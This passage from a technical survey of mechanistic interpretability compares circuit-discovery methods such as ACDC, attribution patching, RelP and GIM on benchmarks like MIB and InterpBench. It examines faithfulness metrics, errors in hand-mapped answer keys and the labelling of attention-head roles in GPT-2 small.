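Mueller and colleagues computed the random baseline by giving every edge a random score and averaging the results of three draws. On Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, random circuits have a CMD of 0.74 or 0.75 on every task. The figures in the table come from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the results from MIB and adds a method called RelP. The multiple-choice questions ask for an object's colour, which the prompt states, and the science questions come from school tests.

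| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same, with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
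| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The random value is about what random circuits would get if they recovered nothing until they held half of the edges. In that case f stays at 0 up to k = 0.5 and then rises to 1, so CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This value is easy to beat. A method that recovered nothing with 20% of the edges and everything with 50% would get a CMD of 0.35, although a circuit with half of the network's edges explains very little.

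RelP replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with linear approximations when it computes gradients, so a single backward pass is enough. Arora and colleagues call it the best-performing attribution method on MIB, but its average equals that of plain edge attribution patching, and they report only its best variant. On IOI and arithmetic, the leading methods have CMD scores so close to 0 that they are hard to tell apart.

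### Known and unknown circuits give different rankings

MIB also makes it possible to compare the two kinds of evidence. These are results from Mueller and colleagues for the known-circuit network and for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact activation patching on edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
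| Edge attribution patching, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a trained mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Like exact patching, information flow routes does better on one metric than the other, with a respectable AUROC but a poor CMD. It scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without any intervention.

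The two rows for plain attribution patching differ in what replaces a component's output. Using activations from a counterfactual input gives a far better CMD than using mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB also uses counterfactual inputs to evaluate every circuit. On the known circuit, however, the version with mean activations scores slightly higher. A low CMD may therefore partly reflect a match between how a researcher found the circuit and how the benchmark tests it.

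The AUROC column is only weak evidence about which method is best. It comes from one small network, and random scores got 0.44 when they should average 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise. Its ranking also disagrees with InterpBench, where plain attribution patching did poorly and integrated gradients helped. Here, plain attribution patching is about as good as the version with integrated gradients over inputs.

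### Scores since the first release

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition at a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team combined existing methods. Their strongest entry averages the edge scores from three kinds of attribution patching and from a trained mask that starts from attribution scores. It reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, the best earlier method.

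A second team kept the attribution scores but selected edges differently. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data, dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, and reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. This gave CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, where earlier edge attribution methods scored between 0.09 and 0.16.

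The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. Small gains over the older methods are also uncertain, because the results table labels all the scores as coming from a private test set, but the older methods' scores are identical to those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public one. None of the entries has a score on the known-circuit network, so the competition measured progress on faithfulness but not whether the new methods find the right edges more often.

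*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain in CPR. Its method, GIM, averaged 2.13 across MIB's models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs and 0.27 for random scores.

GIM corrects for a way in which attention can hide a component's importance. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions, and the first two carry the same information. If a researcher ablates the raw score for one of them, the weight shifts to the other and the head's output stays the same. Gradients fail for the same reason. If s(k) is the weight on position k and g(k) is how strongly the answer depends on that weight, the gradient for the raw score of position j is

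s(j) × sum over k of s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

The gradient is close to zero when the positions with substantial attention weight all have the same g, even if the answer depends on them together. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the weights as if attention were spread more evenly, which brings in positions with different information and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also makes two corrections for other interactions in the network.

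GIM's gain is limited to CPR, and on CMD it is only comparable to attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that its advantage lies in telling helpful components from harmful ones. A CPR of 2.13 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits prefer the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does. GIM is therefore good at finding components that promote the right answer, but the circuits it finds do not behave like the model.

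### How CMD can reward a mistake

CMD has a different problem with harmful components, even though Mueller and colleagues designed it to include them. Suppose a network has four edges whose effects on f are additive. One lowers f by 0.8 and the other three each raise it by 0.6, so the full network has f = 1.

A method that measures these effects perfectly will rank the harmful edge first, because it has the largest effect. As the circuit grows from one edge to four, f is −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 1. By the trapezoidal rule, CMD is 1.025, which is worse than the random baselines in MIB. A second method makes the serious error of missing the harmful edge and ranking it last. Its circuits have f values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 1, which give a CMD of 0.475, less than half that of the first method.

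This happens because CMD measures how closely every intermediate circuit matches the whole model, and a circuit that contains a strong harmful edge without the edges that balance it will match badly. The effect should be smaller in networks with thousands of edges, where the strongest edges are rarely all harmful. It may still partly explain why reserving a share of each circuit for positive edges helped in the shared task, since that rule can improve a circuit's balance without improving the estimate of any edge's effect.

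### Limits of the known circuits

A network built with a known circuit could show whether a method has found a harmful component, but only if the circuit contains one. In InterpBench's IOI circuit, one head finds the repeated name, a second passes this on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. This circuit has no counterpart to the negative or backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the heads that complicate faithfulness scores the most.

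The labels in this network are also coarse, because each step of the program corresponds to a whole layer. Training requires the layer as a whole to behave correctly, so one of its four heads might carry out the step alone while the others contribute nothing. Mueller and colleagues followed the same procedure for their IOI network. If they also assigned steps to whole layers, a method could lose AUROC for correctly giving a low score to a head that contributes nothing.

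Every InterpBench network performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. A method that finds circuits in a language model must therefore separate each circuit from everything else the model does, and InterpBench barely tests this. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

They still argue that the benchmark is a useful minimum standard, because a method that cannot find the circuit in such a simple network will not give faithful results in a large one. This inference assumes that the built networks are easier in every respect, but their very small gradients make them harder for some methods. The inference may fail for exact patching, although the method's low CMD on GPT-2 small does not prove that it found the right edges there.

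## Recovering circuits that researchers have already mapped

Researchers have mapped circuits by hand in a few ordinary trained networks, and these published circuits can serve as answer keys for testing a metric. Every component or edge in the circuit counts as a positive and everything else as a negative. A good metric should score the positives higher, and AUROC measures this as it does for built networks. Unlike the circuit in a built network, a hand-mapped circuit may contain mistakes.

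### ACDC on five circuits

Conmy and colleagues used this test in 2023 to evaluate ACDC, their algorithm that removes edges one at a time. They compared its results with five known circuits. Researchers had mapped three of these by hand: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a four-layer network. The other two were Tracr circuits. They also tested subnetwork probing and a head importance score, which is attribution patching without the sign, for comparison with ACDC.

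ACDC returns a set of edges rather than a score for each edge, so one run gives only one true-positive rate (the share of the circuit's edges that it keeps) and one false-positive rate (the share of all other edges that it keeps). Running it at many thresholds gives the pairs of rates that form the ROC curve.

Conmy and colleagues joined these points pessimistically, keeping the curve flat until the next point. Suppose a method has only one point, where it includes 50% of the circuit's edges and 10% of the other edges. The pessimistic area is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while straight lines would give 0.70. An area below 0.5 in their results therefore doesn't necessarily mean a method did worse than chance.

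| Circuit | Edges in the key | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance | ACDC with zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 |
| Tracr, proportion | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversal | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 |

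All columns except the last use resample ablation. ACDC did best on the three circuits mapped by hand. The main text says it also did best on the reversal task, but the figures in the appendix contradict this.

The results depend heavily on the settings. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly but scored close to 0.5 on IOI. The scores for the hand-mapped circuits come from runs that minimised KL divergence. When Conmy and colleagues used each task's own performance measure instead, ACDC's scores fell to 0.589 on IOI and 0.461 on greater-than, while the head importance score method reached 0.836 and 0.706.

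ACDC also had trouble finding components that work against the right answer. When it optimised logit difference, it never found the negative name movers. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it also included many heads outside the published circuit.

### Errors in the answer keys

Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-made circuits probably contain extra edges and lack some important ones, which limits what their comparison can establish.

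The IOI key shows how a key can come to include extra edges. Wang and colleagues described classes of heads and how the classes feed into each other. Conmy and colleagues turned this into a list of edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next, then adding all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. Nobody had tested each of the resulting 1,041 edges. The evidence on MLP layers was especially thin. Wang and colleagues had found that the model could still do the task when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together.

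The IOI circuit also appears to be incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This gap should have been small if the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task.

The docstring circuit, as originally mapped, has clearer faults. It included heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Conmy and colleagues left out because they are irrelevant on these prompts. It also lacked head 1.0, which ACDC found and the circuit's discoverers later added to improve performance.

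Even after the corrections, the 37-edge reference circuit cannot do the task. Its average logit difference is −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full network. One ACDC run found a 98-edge circuit that reached 0.32 and so reproduces the behaviour far better. At least 61 of its edges still count as false positives, because the reference circuit has only 37.

Such errors lower the score that even a perfect method can get. Suppose 20% of the edges in the IOI key don't belong there, and a perfect method ranks the real edges first and all others in random order. The real edges in the key rank above nearly all the edges outside it, but the wrong ones rank above only about half, so the method's AUROC is about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. ACDC's 0.869 could therefore be close to the best possible score or well below it, depending on how many of the 1,041 edges are wrong.

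### Methods since ACDC

Attribution patching has largely replaced ACDC because it is much faster. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) supports the switch, but ACDC did better than plain attribution patching on the InterpBench networks, so it is still unclear which method is the most accurate.

ACDC has no clear successor at recovering known circuits, because researchers now mostly compare methods by faithfulness. The strongest recent candidates are refinements of attribution patching and ensembles of several methods, such as the leading IOI entry in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe.

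### How much overlap to expect by chance

A simpler way to use a published circuit is to take the highest-scoring heads and count how many of them belong to it. The count needs a chance level. If a researcher picks 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, each has a 26/144 chance of being in the IOI circuit, so the expected overlap is

26 × 26 / 144 ≈ 4.7 heads

The overlap has a standard deviation of about 1.8 across random draws. A random set shares eight or more heads with the circuit about 6% of the time, and nine or more about 2% of the time. A metric therefore needs to recover at least nine of the circuit's heads to beat chance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

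This threshold is too low for a metric that favours late layers. If each head's score is just its layer number, the top 26 are the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 plus two from layer 9. With ties broken at random, these include 9.7 circuit heads on average. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit. These sets share about 7.2 heads with the circuit on average.

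The size of the selection also matters. In one run on IOI, ACDC kept only nine heads, and all nine were in the circuit. That is only 35% of the circuit's heads, but the chance that nine randomly chosen heads would all be in the circuit is about one in 18 million.

### AUROC and precision at the circuit's size

When few components belong to the circuit, AUROC can be high even if a metric's top-ranked components are wrong. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges in the graph that Conmy and colleagues used. The IOI key includes 1,041 of them and excludes the other 31,882. Suppose a metric ranks 2,000 wrong edges first, then all the circuit's edges, then everything else. Each circuit edge ranks above 29,882 of the 31,882 edges outside the circuit, so the AUROC is 0.94. But if a researcher takes the top 1,041 edges as the circuit, all of them will be wrong.

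To calculate precision at the circuit's size, the researcher takes as many top-ranked components as the circuit contains and finds the share that belong to it. In the example, this precision is 0%, compared with 3.2% for a random ranking. It also equals the share of the circuit recovered, because the selection and the circuit are the same size.

AUROC and precision differ less for heads, because 18% of them are in the IOI circuit. If a ranking puts ten wrong heads first, followed by all 26 circuit heads, AUROC is 0.92 and precision is 62%.

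A method with a low AUROC can also be useful to a researcher who wants a short list of reliable edges. On the greater-than task, ACDC had an AUROC of only 0.461 with the task's own performance measure, yet one run with that measure kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand.

Precision at the circuit's size is more informative when that size is well established and someone will study only the top of the ranking. AUROC is more useful when the size is uncertain, as it is for IOI. It is also more useful for comparing networks with different shares of circuit components, because its chance level is always 0.5. Precision is also coarse for small circuits, since a single head changes it by almost four percentage points when the circuit has 26 heads.

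### Using measured effects as the answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by patching every component and checking a metric against the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests attribution patching this way. For each attention head, it compares the estimated effect with the change that activation patching produced in the log-probability of the right answer.

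Attribution patching goes wrong because it extrapolates from the slope at one point. Suppose the output measure is a³ and a patch changes a from 1 to 2. The true change is 8 − 1 = 7, but the slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates 3. It misses the effect of the slope's own increase along the way. For a whole vector of activations, the full expression is

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

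where δ is the change in the head's output and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the output measure. The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second is the second-order error, which Zhang and Wang found to be the main source of inaccuracy. In the example it is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, which raises the estimate to 6 and leaves a remainder of 1.

Computing all of H would take far too much compute, but the correction needs only the product of H and δ. A second backward pass computes this by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, the correction took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

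The remainder can be large when δ is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the example, two steps give estimates of 2.25 and 4.5, for a total of 6.75, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25.

The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

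The correction does not always help. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

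On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left most of it.

### One head accounts for most of the gain on IOI

Zhang and Wang also compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of heads in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Attribution patching scored between 0.35 and 0.72, depending on the model and task. If there were no ties, it put 68% to 86% of pairs in the right order. The correction barely changed the overall ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, τ went from 0.568 to 0.567.

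The improvement was near the top of the ranking, which a researcher would use to choose heads for a circuit. The next table shows how many of the k heads with the largest measured effects each method ranked in its top k.

| Size of the top group | Attribution patching | With one correction step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 26 | 25 | 26 |

For 20 heads, the correction raises recovery from 95% to 100%, a difference of one head, 4.11. This head ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, so it must also be the one missing from the top 15 and the top 26. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, which moved the head to 12th place but is still little more than half of its true effect of 0.765.

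This is one head in one model, tested on 50 prompts. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 49.1% of the top 20 heads, and five correction steps raised this only to 53.8%. These figures seem to be averages over single prompts, so we can't compare them directly with the IOI counts, but they suggest that IOI is a favourable case.

Zhang and Wang describe head 4.11 as a duplicate token head, which is probably a mistake, since Wang and colleagues appear to class it as a previous token head. Zhang and Wang report that its attention forms a diagonal, which fits a head that always attends to the token before. A duplicate token head would attend from the second mention of a name to the first. Zhang and Wang also swap Wang and colleagues' labels for two other heads, calling 10.7 a name mover and 9.9 a negative name mover, and they count 23 heads in the published circuit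 instead of 26.

This doesn't affect the rankings, which depend only on measured effects, but it does undermine their explanation that attribution patching fails on 4.11 because of how the head detects repeated names. If 4.11 is a previous token head, its signal reaches the answer through induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. Each adds curvature, which could explain the large error equally well.

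### What agreement with each key proves

A low-compute estimate that agrees with an answer key measured by exact patching approximates exact patching well, but exact patching may itself pick the wrong components. Exact patching on edges did worse than chance on Mueller and colleagues' known circuit, so an estimate that matched it perfectly would have done equally badly.

Redundancy can make measured effects misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. Patching a component in one circuit changes nothing, because the other still works. A key based on measured effects would therefore count every component in both circuits as unimportant. GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this on IOI. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

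Researchers can find components whose effects don't show up in isolation by removing several heads at once, studying attention patterns and following up surprising results. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, so agreement with their circuit is evidence that a metric detects more than isolated effects. The evidence is weaker than agreement with an independent answer key would be, because they also relied on patching. A metric based on patching could agree with them partly because both miss the same things. It could also score lower for finding a different circuit that is equally faithful.

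Methods that do well against a measured answer key can do poorly on other tests, and vice versa. GIM had a much higher CPR than attribution patching with integrated gradients, but it recovered fewer of the top heads than plain attribution patching in 17 of Zhang and Wang's 18 comparisons. Zhang and Wang's own five-step correction did better on both kinds of test. It beat attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients, on both CPR and CMD in five of six combinations of model and task. But its CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small is below the best ensemble's 2.43.

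Accurate estimates of components' effects are also becoming faster to obtain. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a test on GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the median error in that sample. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of single components' effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because the components in a circuit act together.

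## Ranking heads whose functions are known

A metric can score circuit heads above other heads without telling the circuit heads apart. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide an example. They average each head's attention over a large body of text and use the average to predict what the head will write in a particular context. They then measure how far the head's real output is from this prediction:

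deviation = 1 − cos(actual output, predicted output)

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by deviation on ordinary text. Heads known for learning from the context clustered at the top, but heads that track position or content also ranked high. The metric would probably do well against random heads, but you can't tell from a high score which function a head has. Adler and colleagues present deviation only as a general measure of context-specific computation. The claim that a metric detects induction heads is stronger, and requires evidence that induction heads score higher than heads with other functions.

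### Comparing each role with every other role

The test has four steps:

1. Fix the role labels, using evidence that does not involve the metric.
2. Write down the expected order of the roles, or the expected sign, before computing any scores.
3. Compute the AUROC for each pair of roles, with the heads of one role as positives and those of the other as negatives.
4. Shuffle the labels among heads in the same layer, and count how often the shuffled labels give an AUROC at least as high as the real ones.

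The seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit form 21 pairs. A metric claimed to detect the function of one class needs to be tested only on the six pairs that include that class. The lowest of the six AUROCs matters most, because the average can be high even when the metric fails to separate the target class from one of the others.

Step 4 is difficult in GPT-2 small because most roles have layers to themselves. These are the labels from Wang and colleagues:

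| Role | Heads |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

Name movers never share a layer with S-inhibition heads. The layer number alone therefore separates these two roles with an AUROC of 1. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the AUROC, so the p-value is always 1.

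Only name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers share layers with one another. For name movers and backup name movers, there are six ways to assign the labels in layer 9 and five in layer 10, which makes 30 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/30, or 0.033. For negative and backup name movers, there are 15 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 0.067. Name movers and negative name movers share only layer 10, with one head each, so their p-value cannot be lower than 0.5.

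None of these comparisons could stay significant after correction for all three. A researcher can get more evidence by repeating the test in several models, or by giving every head a continuous score for each role instead of labelling a few heads. Reporting the layer number's AUROC next to the metric's also helps, because it shows how well the heads can be ranked by depth alone.

### How heads get their labels

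Researchers usually label previous token, duplicate token and induction heads by running the model on random tokens that repeat, such as "cup sky tin cup sky tin". At the second "cup", each kind of head should attend to a different place:

- A previous token head attends to the "tin" just before it.
- A duplicate token head attends to the first "cup".
- An induction head attends to the first "sky", which is the token that followed "cup" last time.

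A head's score for a role is its average attention to the matching position. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot predict the continuation from their meaning.

Turning these scores into labels requires a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the scores for GPT-2 small and found far more previous token and induction heads than duplicate token heads. They therefore extended the previous token and induction labels to any unlabelled head in the top ten for either role. They also replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 as a duplicate token head, because head 0.5 scored highest for that role in their replication. Their final list has 36 labelled heads instead of 26.

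Some heads fit more than one label. Yamagiwa and colleagues list head 10.7 as a negative name mover, but it also has a high induction score. A metric that ranked it among the induction heads might be right, but the test would count this as an error. Leaving such heads out or allowing them two labels avoids the problem.

Attention scores also show where a head attends, which does not always indicate what it does. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) scored heads in Llama-2-7B both by their attention and by how much patching them raised the probability of the token to be copied. The correlation between the two scores was 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other. Researchers using different definitions of an induction head would agree on many heads but not all.

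Labels can also hide variation between prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover head could carry entirely different internal signals on different prompt templates while keeping its general role. A metric that responds to those signals might rank the head differently on each template.

A head's label is most reliable when it holds under several definitions and on several templates. If a metric's AUROC changes a lot when the researcher switches to another reasonable set of labels, the result depends as much on the labels as on the metric.

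### Negative name movers and the sign of a score

Negative name movers lower the logits that name movers raise, so a metric that measures a head's effect on the correct answer should give the two roles opposite signs.

Absolute scores hide this difference. Suppose a metric gives the three name movers scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the two negative name movers −1.5 and −0.7. With the signs, name movers score higher in all six pairs and the AUROC is 1. Without them, name movers score higher in only two pairs and the AUROC is 0.33. Both roles would still have much higher absolute scores than a typical head, whose score is near zero, so the metric would do very well in a comparison with random heads. The head importance score that Conmy and colleagues tested drops the sign, so it cannot pass this test however well it recovers the circuit.

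The researcher has to choose the sign convention in advance. If the score is the change in logit difference when a corrupted output replaces a head's clean output, helpful heads get negative scores and negative name movers get positive ones. With only two negative name movers, a metric that assigned signs at random would get both right a quarter of the time, so this check is most useful for quickly catching a bad metric.

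### Backup name movers and what happens after an ablation

Backup name movers are a test of whether a metric measures what a head is doing now or what it could do, because they should score low until the name movers are gone. The researcher can check this in three steps:

1. Score every head in the intact model.
2. Ablate the three name movers and score every head again.
3. Compare the change in the backup heads' scores with the change in other heads in the same layers.

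The third step is needed because the model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. Removing three large outputs can change this scaling and therefore the measured contribution of every remaining head.

A backup head can respond to the ablation only if it is in a later layer than at least one of the ablated name movers. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so heads 9.0 and 9.7 receive the same input with or without the ablation, and their output cannot change. They still count as backup heads because Wang and colleagues selected backup heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, without requiring a rise. A metric based on a head's own output should therefore show a clear rise for at most six of the eight.

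These six heads share layers 10 and 11 with 15 heads outside the circuit. Shuffling the labels within each layer gives 210 × 55 = 11,550 arrangements, so this comparison can produce a much lower p-value than any comparison between two roles.

Metrics computed from the weights alone cannot pass this test, because ablating one head's output doesn't change the other heads' weights. If such a metric gives backup heads high scores in the intact model, the scores may correctly reflect their ability to move names. The scores are wrong only if the metric is supposed to measure the heads' current contribution.

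### A weight-only predictor of induction heads

Most recent tests of metrics that detect particular functions compare the target heads with all other heads or with random ones. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a score for finding induction heads without running the model. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. Many recent models rotate these vectors by an angle that depends on the position, so the result of the comparison can depend on the distance between the tokens. Bento's score, ρ, measures how strong this dependence can be:

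ρ = average over distances Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²

G is the matrix the head uses to compare two tokens at distance zero, and P(Δ) is the change in that matrix at distance Δ. If ρ is zero, the head's raw attention scores are the same at every distance included in the average.

An induction head attends to matching content wherever it occurs, so it should have a low ρ. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in the best case and the lowest 30% in the worst, Mistral-7B. That model has 1,024 heads, so someone using ρ to find those ten would have to check about 300.

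Bento calls a low ρ necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations cover all heads in each model, with no separate results for other roles and no control for layer. Duplicate token heads and name movers also attend based on content, so they should probably have a low ρ too. Previous token heads attend based on position and should have a high one. The score may therefore separate induction heads from previous token heads but not from duplicate token heads, and testing those two pairs would be more informative than another correlation over all heads. In its favor, ρ has no parameters to fit and uses no text, so nobody could have tuned it to the induction scores.

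### Searching for name movers

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) store statistics about each component in a structured record called a Manifestation Unit, so that users can search for components in plain language. On GPT-2 small, each search returned 30 heads. They report recovering five of the seven known name movers in layers 7 to 9.

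That figure is higher than the average recall over eight wordings of the query, which was 0.411, or just under three heads out of seven. A random set of 30 heads would contain about 1.5 of the seven. Chouman and colleagues report 1.75 times the recall of random retrieval, but elsewhere they give random retrieval a recall of 0.304, which would make the ratio 1.35.

The target set doesn't match the published roles. Wang and colleagues identified three name movers, in layers 9 and 10. All the heads in their circuit from layers 7 and 8 are S-inhibition heads. Even counting backup heads, layers 7 to 9 contain only four name movers, so at least three of the seven targets must have another function. A search that returned S-inhibition heads could therefore count as a success. Comparing the results only with random heads would not show whether the search distinguishes name movers from S-inhibition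 heads.

The records were also partly fitted to known heads. The first version described heads by grammatical features and recovered 3 of 16 reference heads. Chouman and colleagues then switched to features from earlier circuit research, such as attention to the previous token or to the indirect object, and recovered 13 of 16. Attending to the indirect object is close to the definition of a name mover. The team fixed its predictions for the GPT-2 experiments before computing the outcomes, but that does not make the new features independent of the labels.

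### Overlap between heads with the same role

Yamagiwa and colleagues came closer to comparing roles. A head in GPT-2 small has separate weight matrices for its queries, keys, values and output, and each uses 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The projection kernel measures how much two of these 64-dimensional subspaces overlap:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The θ are the angles between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, and it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, for two random subspaces. Since PK is a sum of squares, it cannot distinguish heads that raise the right answer from heads that lower it.

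The first test was whether pairs of heads with a high PK tend to include labelled heads. It treated all the roles as one group and used the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is about 0.25 because 36 of the 144 heads have labels. PK averaged 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the composition score, an older measure of how strongly two heads connect.

The second test was whether heads with the same role overlap more than other pairs do. PK averaged an AUROC of 0.809, and the composition score averaged 0.785. But at most about 6% of the 10,296 pairs consist of two labelled heads, so nearly all the comparisons are with pairs that include an unlabelled head.

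Depth could also explain the AUROC, because heads with the same role tend to be in the same or neighbouring layers. Ranking pairs only by how close their layers are would give an AUROC of about 0.88 for name movers and for S-inhibition heads, higher than PK's average over all roles.

The precision results are harder to explain this way. PK averaged 0.047, against 0.013 for the composition score. Chance precision is much lower because same-role pairs are extremely rare. There are only 15 pairs of induction heads, for example, so chance for that role is about 0.0015. Layer closeness would not raise precision much either, because 792 pairs share a layer and only one is a pair of name movers. PK therefore seems to contain some information about roles. It has no parameters to fit, and the extra labels came from attention scores rather than from PK. A direct test would use only pairs of labelled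 heads and compare same-role with different-role pairs at equal layer distances.

### Recovering the connections between roles

Wang and colleagues also described how heads in some roles affect heads in others, which allows a more specific test. In their account, S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, duplicate token and induction heads supply the values that S-inhibition heads copy, and previous token heads supply the induction heads' keys.

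Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a metric against these claims. Their method starts from one head and works backward through a single run of the model, dividing credit among the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed. It assigns credit separately for the head's queries, keys and values. They ran it on 100 IOI prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit. Each cell in the table gives the median rank of a role and, in brackets, how often it appeared in the ranking.

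| Receiving input | Name mover | S-inhibition | Induction | Duplicate token | Previous token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name movers' queries | 2 (33%) | **1 (100%)** | 4 (63%) | 18 (5%) | 10 (56%) |
| Name movers' keys | – | 10 (48%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (19%) | 14 (46%) |
| S-inhibition heads' values | – | – | **2 (96%)** | **1 (95%)** | 10 (21%) |
| Induction heads' keys | – | – | 21 (3%) | 8 (10%) | **3 (98%)** |

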